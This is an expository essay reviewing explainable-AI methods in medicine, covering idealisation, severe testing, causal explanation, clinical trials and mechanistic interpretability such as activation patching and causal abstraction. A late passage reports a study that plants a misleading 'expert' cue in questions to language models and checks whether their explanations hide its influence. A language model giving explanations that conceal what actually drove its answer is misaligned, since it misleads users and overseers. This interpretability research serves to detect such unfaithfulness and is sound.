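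The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she said, we would need only the explanation. Others have called such explanations rationalisations that give people the false impression that they understand a model.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs this objection as an argument. A method such as LIME explains a network by using a second model, which computes a different function and sometimes gives a different output. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts that the second model has these faults but rejects the claim about understanding, because scientific models often have the same faults. For example, students who learn Newton's mechanics gain some real understanding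 of why objects fall, although the theory is less accurate than general relativity.

Such deliberate simplifications are called idealisations. Fleisher holds that people understand why something happened if they have information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it. He takes the idea of causal patterns from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, who draws on Woodward's theory of causation. A talk abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, applies this to methods such as LIME, which leave out features with little causal importance and highlight the patterns that matter to the output.

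This is a good answer to the claim that every inaccurate explanation is worthless, but it does not protect every inaccurate explanation. Consider two cases, in both of which half of the images show an opacity and half carry the marker:

- A network flags 98% of the images with the marker and 2% of the others. Someone says that it flags images with the marker.
- The original scanner model is in use at a hospital where the marker is on 98% of the images with an opacity and 2% of the others. Someone says that the model flags lung opacities.

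Both explanations match the model's output for 98% of images. The first is a reasonable idealisation, because it ignores only a few exceptions. The second is a rationalisation, because it cites a feature that has no effect on the output. Fleisher's account classifies both correctly because it requires an explanation to give information about causes. Checking how often each explanation matches the model would not reveal this difference, so someone would have to edit the images to see which features affect the output.

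Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also rejects Rudin's argument, arguing that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth. She tries to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. One difference may be whether people know what the simplification leaves out. A physicist who ignores air resistance can usually estimate the resulting error, but a doctor looking at a LIME explanation usually can't, unless someone has measured how well it matches the model on real images.

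Fleisher points out that LIME warns users when it cannot find a reasonably faithful formula. This only partly answers the objection by Afroogh and colleagues that a stand-in's faithfulness may be unknown, because the warning concerns only how faithful the formula is on the altered copies of the input.

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. Fleisher (2023) calls this one of the biggest problems for XAI and again proposes treating the methods as idealised models. This could account for some of the disagreement, since two idealisations may serve different purposes. For example, the two common versions of SHAP score the opacity differently because they answer different questions. This proposal does not account for cases where LIME gives different scores for the same image on two runs, because the question is the same both times.

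Fleisher also says that someone refused a loan deserves the real reason. If the bank tells her that her income was too low when the decision was based on something else, it has failed to respect her right to an explanation. He therefore defends explanations that leave out minor factors, but his defence would not cover a bank that gives the wrong reason.

### How to test an explanation severely

Watson instead criticizes most methods for not even estimating how often their explanations are wrong. He relies on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. Passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the test is severe in this sense.

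Suppose someone tests the explanation "the model flags lung opacities" on five random images from the scanner hospital. Although the explanation is false, it has about a one in three chance of predicting all five outputs correctly (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A test on five images that each have an opacity or a marker, but not both, is much more severe, because the explanation will predict all five outputs incorrectly.

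To estimate a method's error rate, researchers could apply it to models whose workings they already know and count how often it highlights a feature that makes no difference. Adebayo and colleagues took a step in this direction with their randomised networks. A method may do well on simple test models and badly on the network a hospital wants to explain, which is a reason to test on more realistic models. Watson's demand is one we make of any other scientific instrument.

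Watson also criticises the field for being unclear about whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the system the model describes. We should ask what the model did if we suspect it misdiagnosed a patient because of his race, but we should ask about the disease if we think the model has found a new sign of it. An explanation can pass a severe test as an account of what the model did and still provide very little evidence about the disease.

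His third complaint is that most methods produce a single finished explanation. He thinks a good explanation usually comes from an exchange in which people ask further questions. For example, a doctor who learns that the marker explains one of the scanner model's flags will probably want to know next whether the model uses any information from the lungs.

### Explaining models as we explain people

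The philosopher John Zerilli suggests explaining a model's decisions the way we explain people's, by ascribing beliefs and goals. We can explain why a doctor prescribed antibiotics without describing her neurons, by saying that she believed the patient had a bacterial infection and wanted to cure it. Erasmus and colleagues list Zerilli among those who think AI's opacity is less of a problem than it seems, because human decision-makers raise similar issues.

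Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If we treat a chess program as wanting to protect its queen, we can often predict its next move without knowing anything about its code.

The scanner model is a difficult case for this approach. A doctor might say that the model flagged an image because it "believed" there was an opacity and "wanted" to alert someone. This explanation leads to the same predictions and mistakes as thinking that the model flags lung opacities. She could correct the explanation by saying that the model "takes the marker as a sign of disease", but she would have to find out about the marker first. Describing a model in terms of beliefs and goals can therefore summarise what tests have revealed about it, but can't replace the tests.

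People's explanations of their own decisions can be rationalisations too, so Zerilli is right that we should not hold AI to a standard that no human meets. But we know more about how people tend to go wrong than about how AI models do. For example, a trained radiologist who says she saw an opacity is unlikely to have relied only on the label in the corner of the image.

### Sullivan on the link between a model and the world

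All of these proposals are mainly about understanding the model. Sullivan had earlier asked what limits our understanding of the world when we study it through a model. According to Watson, Sullivan argues that the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of empirical evidence connecting the model to the thing it describes, rather than complexity itself.

She compares a model that detects melanoma with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors have a lot of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so she thinks the first model can add to our understanding of moles. No comparable evidence connects faces with sexual orientation, so the second model does not help us understand how the two are related, however accurate its guesses are.

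The scanner model supports half of her argument, that removing a model's opacity is not enough to explain the world. We know exactly how the scanner model works, but we learn nothing from this about what causes pneumonia. Boge and Mosig likewise think XAI methods can contribute to scientific research only when scientists integrate them into it appropriately.

It is harder to agree that a model's opacity is no obstacle to learning from it. Doctors have excellent evidence that lung opacities are a sign of pneumonia, but this evidence does not help them learn from the scanner model, whose predictions do not depend on the lungs. Doctors who did not know about the marker could easily assume otherwise. The same could happen with melanoma, where researchers have found a model whose predictions were associated with surgeons' ink marks. Strong evidence about moles would not show that such a model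 had learned anything about them.

Sullivan could reply that evidence for the link has to include evidence about which features the model uses. That seems right, but then reducing link uncertainty requires making the model somewhat less opaque. Fleisher adds that knowing the link might still leave people puzzled. A network may respond to a complicated, nameless combination of features that a doctor cannot recognise, even if the combination is reliably connected with the disease.

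## 2019 to 2026: the dispute over whether medical explanations must be causal

In an example from *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025), a cardiologist uses a risk calculator called SCORE-2 and tells a patient that her risk of heart disease is high. The patient will probably ask why, and what she can do about it. An attribution method can identify the measurements that raised the calculator's estimate, and a counterfactual explanation can show changes that would lower it. But the patient is asking about her heart, and changes that lower the estimate may not reduce her actual risk.

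Some researchers conclude that a medical explanation must convey the causes of disease. Others reply that doctors have long used treatments nobody could explain, and can use an accurate model in the same way.

### Causability

Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, made an early case for causal content in medical explanations. They use "explainability" for a system's technical ability to highlight the parts of the input or the model that contributed to an output. They introduced "causability" to measure how well an explanation helps a human expert understand causes. It depends on how effective, efficient and satisfying the explanation is for a particular purpose. An explanation is effective if it has the right amount of detail, and efficient if it takes little time and effort to follow. They based the word on "usability",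 which designers measure by testing how well people can use a product.

A heatmap that highlights the marker gives the scanner model some explainability, but the heatmap's causability depends on what the viewer knows. A doctor needs to know that the marker means a portable scan to work out why the model is often right about the lungs.

Holzinger and colleagues want researchers to measure explanations on each rung of Pearl's ladder. For a tissue slide, these are their questions:

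- **Association:** What does a feature on the slide tell the pathologist about the disease?
- **Intervention:** If the doctor recommends a certain treatment, will it cure the patient?
- **Counterfactual:** Was it the treatment that cured the patient?

Most learning algorithms contain no causal model for answering the second and third questions. Holzinger and colleagues say someone would have to supply one or match the algorithm's features to the causal model in the expert's head.

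Holzinger and colleagues' own example suggests that a good medical explanation need not state any causes. They asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis of alcoholic steatohepatitis, in which alcohol makes the liver fatty and inflamed. He listed about a dozen findings, including fatty change in roughly 30% of the tissue and swollen liver cells with white blood cells around them. He did not say how alcohol produces these changes, because another pathologist would already know. Holzinger and colleagues say they mean explanations between physicians, so the example fits their definition. But a network that reported the same findings could presumably give an expert the same understanding without containing a causal model.

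A more serious problem is that the definition does not require an explanation to be faithful to the model. At the scanner hospital, a separate explainer could describe the patient's pneumonia without checking what the model responded to. Its causal account could satisfy the doctor and still be wrong about why the model flagged the image.

*Explainable Medical AI* (2025) distinguishes how-explanations from why-explanations and finds that technical writers have concentrated on how-explanations. It argues that explaining why an algorithm judged a mole to be malignant has great epistemic and moral value. But a patient who asks why may want to know either why the algorithm called the mole malignant or why the mole is malignant, and only the second question is about the causes of cancer.

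### A simulated kidney-disease model

Carriero and colleagues used a simulation to show how far attributions can depart from the causes of a disease. They wrote the rules that generated the data, so they knew the true causes:

- Smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure causes kidney disease.
- Age causes kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make people more likely to be in hospital.
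- Diabetes causes kidney disease, and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital wants to diagnose kidney disease among its patients. The model receives each patient's age and whether the patient smokes, has high blood pressure and takes insulin, but not whether the patient has been diagnosed with diabetes.

Carriero and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to train the model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. The model had an AUC of 0.80 on 100,000 new cases, and its risk estimates matched how often patients had the disease. They then calculated SHAP scores for the training cases.

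| Feature | Role in the simulation | What the SHAP scores showed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Does not affect the kidneys | Most important feature, and it raised the predicted risk |
| High blood pressure | Causes kidney disease | Much more important than smoking |
| Age | Raises the risk | Greater age lowered the predicted risk |
| Smoking | Raises the risk through blood pressure | Least important feature |

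Smoking ranks last because it adds little to a prediction that already uses blood pressure. In the simulation, smoking harms the kidneys only by raising blood pressure. Someone who read the ranking as a list of causes would wrongly conclude that smoking hardly matters. Causal Shapley values could give smoking credit for its indirect effect, but they require a causal diagram, which Carriero and colleagues say is rarely available for clinical prediction models.

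The result for age is less obvious. Suppose that half of all people with kidney disease are in hospital, whatever their age, and that among people without the disease, 20% of older people and 2% of younger people are in hospital.

| | 1,000 older people | 1,000 younger people |
|---|---|---|
| Have kidney disease | 100 | 50 |
| In hospital with kidney disease | 50 | 25 |
| In hospital without kidney disease | 180 | 19 |
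| Share of hospital patients who have it | 22% | 57% |

In these invented figures, older people are twice as likely as younger people to have kidney disease. Among hospital patients the pattern reverses, because older people are often there for other reasons. Statisticians call this collider bias, which arises when researchers select cases by something that both variables affect, such as being in hospital.

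It would be a mistake to correct the model for treating age as protective, though a doctor who noticed this might want to, as doctors would have wanted to correct the asthma rule. The asthma rule was dangerous because hospitals might have used it to withdraw the care that produced the pattern. Diagnosing people who are already in hospital does not change how they got there, so the age pattern still holds and makes the diagnosis more accurate. The same model would mislead a family doctor, whose patients are mostly not in hospital. Carriero and colleagues conclude that doctors cannot judge a model only by whether its explanations look medically plausible.

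Insulin comes first because it is a proxy for diabetes, which is not one of the model's inputs. If a patient stopped taking insulin, the model would lower its estimate of her risk, but her kidneys would be no safer and her diabetes would probably get worse.

### Describing and explaining

Carriero and colleagues argue that attributions are what Shmueli called description. A model trained on observed cases learns which things tend to occur together, so an account of the model describes its training data. This is true even if people can read the model. Epidemiologists call it the Table 2 fallacy to treat every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect. It is a mistake because researchers can usually meet the assumptions needed for a causal conclusion for at most one variable, such as a treatment.

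Their argument is convincing for explanations of the disease but does not extend to explanations of the model. Changing the insulin entry from "yes" to "no" while keeping the other entries fixed will normally lower the risk estimate, so by Woodward's standard the insulin prescription helps explain the estimate. The SHAP scores were a reasonable guide to the program and look wrong only when read as claims about the disease.

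Carriero and colleagues also chose three causal structures that they knew would cause trouble, so their simulation shows that attributions can mislead in these ways, but not how often real ones do. They point out that the problem gets harder in practice, where a model may have hundreds of features and nobody knows all the causal relations. They still consider attributions useful for auditing models, exploring data and suggesting hypotheses.

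### Why accuracy might be enough

People who think accuracy is enough can point out that doctors often act without knowing the causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Boge and Mosig note that randomised trials support the use of lithium for bipolar disorder, although researchers still have not established which of several proposed mechanisms is responsible. Some of those mechanisms may only produce side effects.

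Causal theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons once removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials later found that less drastic operations worked as well. In such cases, a doctor who insisted on a causal explanation would have had a false one.

Demanding explanations harms patients who need a diagnosis today if the models doctors can understand detect fewer cases. Suppose 1,000 patients have a dangerous heart rhythm. An opaque model detects 950 of them, and a simpler model that doctors can understand detects 900. Choosing the simpler model means missing 50 more patients, and the doctor's better understanding helps patients only if it changes what she does.

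Babic, Gerke and colleagues take a similar position in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They observe that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and rely on the drugs having been approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and examined by other experts. Babic and colleagues think doctors could trust medical AI on the same basis. They make an exception for decisions that raise questions of fairness, such as which patients get scarce dialysis machines. For these, they would use a model that people can understand from the start, even if it is less accurate, so that everyone can see the rules in advance.

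A model's accuracy justifies using it only for the kind of decision it was tested on. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective could accurately predict deaths under the usual care, but not deaths among patients sent home. Anyone who relies on accuracy alone therefore has to test a model on the task it will perform and use it only for that task.

### Trials of unexplained systems

Researchers can test whether a model helps patients without explaining it. They randomly assign patients to care with or without the model and compare the results. Boge and Mosig point out that such a trial moves the model from the first rung of Pearl's ladder to the second, because the researchers intervene on whether doctors use it.

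Two large trials had encouraging results:

- **Breast screening in Sweden:** Lång and colleagues (2023) compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two people, among more than 80,000 participants. The AI-supported group had a similar rate of cancer detection, with 44% less reading work.
- **Electrocardiograms (ECGs):** Lin and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that alerts doctors to worrying ECGs, in more than 15,000 patients. Significantly fewer patients in the alert group died within 90 days.

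The Swedish study's title describes a randomised, controlled trial, although Boge and Mosig call the study retrospective. A randomised trial is much stronger evidence than a retrospective study. Neither result depends on knowing which features the models use.

Most trials of medical AI are weaker than these. Boge and Mosig cite a 2024 review by Han and colleagues that found 86 trials from the previous five years. Of these, 81% had a positive outcome, but the median trial had only 359 patients, and most took place at a single centre. Many devices also reached the market without a trial. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices through a procedure that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. They want regulators to require more well-designed trials, at least for higher-risk devices.

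The results of even a good trial may not hold after circumstances change. In a trial at the scanner hospital, for example, doctors might read the flagged images first. The flagged half contains 80% of the lung opacities, whereas a random half would contain 50%. Patients with pneumonia would get treatment sooner, and the researchers would correctly conclude that the model helps. If the hospital then bought portable scanners that do not print a marker, the model would clear every image from them, and the researchers could not have foreseen this from the trial.

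### Lemons, limes and vitamin C

Boge and Mosig's main historical example is the use of lemons to treat scurvy. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind gave lemons to sailors with the disease, in what many people regard as the first controlled clinical trial. The British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons in 1797. For more than a century afterwards, Boge and Mosig say, the remedy sometimes failed for reasons nobody understood, and people repeatedly questioned whether it worked.

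Suppliers had boiled the juice to preserve it or stored it in copper, and the navy had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Researchers were also puzzled that guinea pigs got scurvy while rats did not. In 1933 Albert Szent-Györgyi and Norman Haworth identified vitamin C as the substance that prevents the disease. Heat and copper destroy it, the limes contained less of it, and rats make their own. Researchers later found that the body needs vitamin C to make collagen, which holds tissue together. The discovery also allowed manufacturers to produce the vitamin cheaply.

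Boge and Mosig conclude that medicine needs both trials and explanations. A trial should come first, because it is pointless to look for the mechanism of a treatment that does not work. But with only a trial, doctors cannot account for later failures and may stop trusting the treatment. Boge and Mosig expect the same to happen with unexplained AI systems. This argument is their answer to whether reliability should be enough, a question for which they cite Durán and Jongsma.

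A trial of boiled juice against fresh juice would have revealed the problem, so a defender of accuracy could reply that the navy needed more trials, not biochemistry. But someone would first have had to suspect the boiling, and ships' supplies differed in many other ways. People who know about vitamin C know what to measure in any new batch.

Lithium is a harder case for Boge and Mosig, because doctors still use it without an agreed explanation of how it works. They accept that some AI systems may likewise work well in many places for a long time after a trial, and that people will have to decide case by case how much explanation a system needs. Their argument therefore supports looking for explanations, especially after an unexpected failure, but does not show that doctors should refuse to use a system they cannot yet explain.

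The hospital with the new scanners also needs a less demanding explanation than the one that solved the problem of scurvy. Someone who knows that the model responds to the marker can predict what will happen with the new scanners without knowing how bacteria cause pneumonia.

### Turning a heatmap into a testable hypothesis

Researchers often ask an expert to judge whether a heatmap looks sensible. Boge and Mosig object that scientists do not accept other explanations on this basis. They recommend a scheme by Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022) called falsifiable explainable AI, or FXAI, in which a heatmap is only part of an explanation. For a tissue sample, it works like this:

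1. A primary experiment produces data from the sample, such as a microscope image.
2. The network classifies the image as "cancerous" or "cancer-free" and also produces a heatmap.
3. Researchers state a hypothesis that connects the heatmap to the sample itself, such as "the highlighted regions contain tumour".
4. They derive predictions from the hypothesis and test them with further experiments on the same sample.

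For example, they could stain the tissue for genes known to drive cancer, or cut out the highlighted regions with a laser and look for cancer mutations. If the regions contain neither, that casts doubt on both the hypothesis and the network's output.

The scheme tests the tissue as well as the image. The usual counterfactual explanation shows how the image would have to change for the network to call it cancer-free. Testing that against reality would require changing the patient's tissue in the same way, which is usually impossible, whereas staining the existing tissue is routine.

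Schuhmacher and colleagues applied the scheme to their own network. Because the network might have been highlighting bright pixels rather than cancer, they compared its heatmaps with the tumour regions shown by a standard tissue stain. The two were consistent.

Such a test is useful only if the rival hypotheses predict different results. Boge and Mosig express this with a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E, which they take from Schupbach and Sprenger:

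explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The result is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E. Suppose we are at first undecided between "the highlighted regions contain tumour" and "the highlighted regions are just bright", and E is the stain showing tumour there. Under the first hypothesis, E has a probability of 95%.

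| Probability of E if the regions are just bright | Power of "tumour" to explain E | Power of "just bright" to explain E |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (little of the sample is tumour) | 0.89 | −0.82 |
| 90% (most of the sample is tumour) | 0.21 | −0.16 |

In the first row, finding tumour is strong evidence against the rival. In the second, it is very weak evidence, because almost any region would have contained tumour. This reasoning is similar to Watson's demand for severe tests.

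Under this scheme, however, a laboratory test can confirm what is in a highlighted region without confirming that the network used it. Suppose a method draws heatmaps that highlight any lung opacity in the scanner hospital's flagged images. A researcher hypothesizes that the highlighted regions are diseased, and more detailed scans of the patients confirm it. Yet the model flagged the images because of the marker. To rule this out, the researcher also has to edit the images and see whether the output changes. Once the edits have identified the feature that affects the output, the laboratory test can establish what that feature is in the patient.

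Boge and Mosig also suggest using the scheme for causal explanations. A network could produce one heatmap for lung tumours and another for tar deposits, and a researcher could then propose that smoking caused the patient's cancer. Chemical tests could confirm the presence of tar, but not that it caused the tumour, which might have grown anyway. The explanation would therefore still depend on separate evidence that smoking causes cancer.

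### From explaining the model to explaining biology

Boge and Mosig acknowledge that the tumour hypothesis mostly explains the network. Doctors already knew what tumours are, and the tests show only that the network had found them. A second example comes closer to explaining the disease. Some tumours have a defect in DNA repair called microsatellite instability, which helps doctors predict whether immune therapy will work. Wagner and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect it, and a heatmap highlighted areas of mucus that researchers already associated with the defect. This fits the known mechanism but is not a new test of it, because the researchers needed the mechanism to interpret the heatmap.

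Their best example is from drug research. Some compounds act on two different proteins, which can be useful in a medicine. Feldmann and Bajorath (2021) trained classifiers to recognise such compounds for one pair of proteins, but the classifiers usually did no better than guessing on another pair. This suggested that no single chemical structure was responsible in every case. Feldmann and colleagues (2021) then used Shapley values to find the atoms that mattered for particular pairs. For one pair, these atoms formed the structure of caffeine. The model misclassified almost all of the few compounds that contained this structure but acted on only one of the proteins, which is further evidence that it was relying on caffeine.

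This explains only the model, but it suggests that caffeine enables the compounds to act on both proteins. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a different set of caffeine compounds that also acted on both.

Boge and Mosig say that this left only one reasonable explanation, a real connection with caffeine. That seems too strong, because chemists may have tested caffeine compounds against both proteins more often than other compounds, which would put more successes in the records. The finding is still a good reason to do an experiment, and it is more than most researchers have obtained from a heatmap. Boge and Mosig found that in computational pathology, explanations were often testable in principle but nobody had systematically tested them.

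### Whether explanations help clinicians

Doctors rarely have time to run laboratory tests on an explanation before they act. Babic and colleagues think that in this situation post hoc explanations may do more harm than good. They distinguish them from models that people can understand directly, and make several objections:

- **False understanding:** The explanation comes from a second algorithm that approximates the model, so doctors may get only "ersatz understanding", the mistaken impression that they know how the model works.
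- **Instability:** Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, even when experts can see no reason for the difference.
- **Accountability:** After a mistake, an approximate explanation may point investigators to the wrong cause.
- **Overconfidence:** People tend to build a convincing story around an explanation and then trust the output too much.

Boge and Mosig cite a related criticism by Ghassemi and colleagues (2021), that heatmaps can be ambiguous. If a map highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to an opacity, the edge of a rib or the overall brightness. A doctor who expects an opacity is likely to assume the model responded to one.

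These objections show that post hoc explanations are risky, but an approximate explanation can still improve decisions. Suppose a model misreads 10 images in every 100, and a doctor who sees only its outputs notices two of the mistakes, leaving eight wrong decisions. With an imperfect explanation, she might notice five mistakes but reject one correct output, leaving six wrong decisions. But if the explanation made the outputs look more convincing and she noticed no mistakes, there would be ten.

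The same arithmetic weakens the argument that patients always do best with the most accurate model. Suppose a simpler model misreads 13 images instead of 10. If the doctor can follow its reasoning and notices eight of the mistakes, only five wrong decisions remain. The example shows why a hospital should measure the decisions doctors make with a model as well as the model's accuracy. It doesn't show that simpler models are safer in general, since doctors may not be that good at spotting mistakes.

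Only experiments with people can show which of these effects is larger. In the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations made students more suspicious of a bad classifier, but the misleading feature was snow, which is easy to recognise in a photograph. A doctor looking at a heatmap of an X-ray may have a much harder task, particularly if the misleading feature is inside the lungs.

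Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the model does. They compare this to a decision aid that doctors and parents can use together when a baby may be born extremely early, to see how different assumptions affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. They present this as an alternative to explaining the model, but a user who changes one input and observes the output learns what the output depends on, which is causal information about the model. Their proposal therefore provides much of what people wanted from an explanation without the approximate second algorithm.

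### What each use requires

The two sides often have different uses for explanations in mind. Some uses require knowing only what caused the model's output, while others require knowing what causes the disease or what effects a treatment has.

| Use | Is it enough to know what caused the output? | What else someone has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a diagnosis | Often | How closely the feature goes with the disease among these patients |
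| Choosing a treatment | No | What the treatment does to patients like this one |
| Advising a patient | No | Which causes of the disease the patient can change |
| Finding new biology | Only as a starting point | Whether changing the feature changes the biological process |

A sign can be good evidence of a disease without causing it, as Koplik spots are of measles. In the kidney simulation, an insulin prescription is useful evidence because it points to diabetes. If a doctor checking a diagnosis already knows that the patient has diabetes, and learns that the insulin raised the model's estimate, she can see that this part of the estimate adds no new information. To use the model on different patients, she needs some knowledge of causes outside the model. If she knew why older hospital patients have less kidney disease, for example, she would know not to expect the same pattern in a family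 practice.

To choose a treatment, a doctor has to know what would happen with it and without it. She can't learn that from an explanation of a purely predictive model, however faithful the explanation is. She can learn it from a randomised trial, even if the trial doesn't reveal the mechanism, as with lithium. Carriero and colleagues mention models designed to predict the effect of one particular treatment. Such a model can help her choose, but its features other than the treatment need not be causes.

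**Advising a patient.** Suppose a woman in the kidney simulation smokes and takes insulin. If her doctor based his advice on the attributions, he would worry about the insulin and ignore the smoking. He should instead help her stop smoking and make sure she keeps taking the insulin. He needs evidence that stopping would lower her risk, but he doesn't need to know every step by which smoking damages the kidneys. Explanations most need causal content when they are used to advise a patient, because she will act on what she hears.

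Researchers looking for new biology can use attributions to decide where to look, as they did with caffeine. To find out whether the caffeine part of the molecule is responsible for its effect on both proteins, chemists would have to alter that part and see whether the compound still acts on them. Boge and Mosig suggest that chemists who cannot make the altered compound compare a large, varied group of chemicals that contain caffeine with a similar group that do not.

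## 2020 to 2026: explaining outputs by intervening inside the network

Editing an X-ray can show that the scanner model responds to the marker, but not how the marker leads the network to flag the X-ray. Since about 2020, researchers have studied these internal steps by changing values inside a network while it runs. They call the field mechanistic interpretability and hope to describe what a network does as a short series of steps that a person can follow.

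### Information that a network contains but does not use

Researchers can examine a network by training a small program, called a probe, to detect some property from the network's internal activity. If a probe can tell from that activity alone whether an X-ray shows a lung opacity, the network contains that information but may not use it.

Suppose the scanner network has two internal units just before its output. Unit L is 1 if the image shows a lung opacity and 0 otherwise. Unit M is 1 if the image has the marker and 0 otherwise. The network flags the image if M is above 0.5, and nothing in the network depends on L, so removing L would not change the output. A probe that reads L will still detect every opacity, which might lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the network flags images because they show opacities.

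*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Unit L meets the first condition but not the second, and a probe tests only the first.

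### Activation patching

To find out what a network uses, researchers copy a value from one run into another, which they call activation patching or an interchange intervention. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces this line of work to a 2020 study in which Vig and colleagues followed gender bias through the layers of a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. For the scanner network, patching works like this:

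1. Run the network on one image, called the base, and note the output.
2. Run it on a different image, called the source, and save the internal values.
3. Run it on the base again, but replace one internal value with the saved value from the source.
4. Let the network finish the calculation, and see whether the output has changed.

In this example, the base is the X-ray of the woman in intensive care, which has both an opacity and the marker, and the source is an X-ray with neither.

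| Value copied from the source | L | M | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Flag |
| L | 0 | 1 | Flag |
| M | 1 | 0 | Clear |

The output depends on M, not L. Copying the value is an intervention in Woodward's sense, applied to part of the network instead of the image. The copied value comes from a real run, so the network produces it for some image. An arbitrary number might put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

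A unit may contribute to the output even if patching it changes nothing. If a network had two copies of M and flagged the image when either was 1, patching one copy would leave the woman's flag in place. A patch that changes the output can also mislead, because disturbing a network may alter its output whatever the copied value represents. One useful check is to copy M from another image that has the marker, which should leave the output unchanged.

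*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much such checks can matter. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then looked for traces of this cue in the models' activity while they explained their answers. In the strongest case, he found a pattern that predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95 (1 is perfect), and editing it changed the model's next-word probabilities. But editing a meaningless pattern, fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels, produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. A comparison with random edits of similar geometry would not have revealed the problem.

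### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching one unit shows that it matters, but a full explanation also has to cover how the parts work together. Geiger and others have developed a standard for such explanations, called causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two diamonds and two smiley faces get a "yes", because both pairs match. A natural algorithm has three steps:

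1. Check whether the first two objects are the same.
2. Check whether the last two are the same.
3. Answer "yes" if the two checks gave the same result.

Changing the result of step 2 from "same" to "different" for the diamonds and faces makes the algorithm output "no". To test whether a network works this way, researchers look for the part that holds the result of step 2. They replace its value with the value it had in a run where the last two objects differed. If the algorithm describes the network, the network should also output "no".

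The general condition is

τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. Applying i to the network, running it and translating the resulting state with τ must give the same result as applying ω(i) to the algorithm and running it.

Researchers measure how well the algorithm matches the network by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm abstracts the network exactly at a score of 100% and approximately at lower scores.

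We can calculate the score for the scanner network by drawing the base and the source at random from the hospital's images.

| Proposed algorithm | Unit that supposedly holds the feature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if there is a marker | M | 100% |
| Flag if there is a lung opacity | L | 50% |
| Flag if there is a lung opacity | M | 80% |

In the second row, the algorithm's output depends on whether the source has an opacity, while the network's output still depends on whether the base has a marker, so the two agree only by chance. The false explanation "it flags lung opacities" therefore predicts 80% of ordinary outputs but only 50% of outputs after an intervention on L.

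The third row shows that intervening inside a network does not remove correlations between features in the source images. A researcher who tried several units and kept the one with the best score would label M "opacity" and get 80%, because most source images have both features or neither. If every source image had one feature without the other, the score would be 0%.

Trained networks usually spread information about a property over many units, so researchers look for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. In the experiment with pairs of objects that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of units in the trained network. They succeeded after rotating the space of the units' values so that each step of the algorithm corresponded to a direction. A method called distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by adjusting the mapping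 between network and algorithm until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because the mapping is trained to produce this match, a close match may reflect the mapping more than the network.

### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs the task, if there is no limit on how complex the mapping can be. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that each possible output can be produced by setting the activations of any one layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm.

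The reason is roughly that a flexible enough mapping can act as a lookup table. If each input produces a distinct state in the network, the mapping can identify the inputs and compute what the algorithm would output after the swap. Agreement then comes from the mapping, which puts the network into a state that produces that output.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one test, the model must complete a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends as Kristi gives something to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm keeps track of the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, it scored 100% on untrained language models with random weights. These models had no method for choosing the name, so the score was not evidence of one. Linear mappings, a restricted class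 that includes rotations, came close to a perfect score only after the model had finished training.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They grant that a network implements every algorithm that fits it, because each mapping tells us how to control the network, but they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a network will do with inputs we haven't tried, and a contrived mapping won't help us predict that. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this when the flexible mapping scored poorly on a final test whose sentences used different names from those in training.

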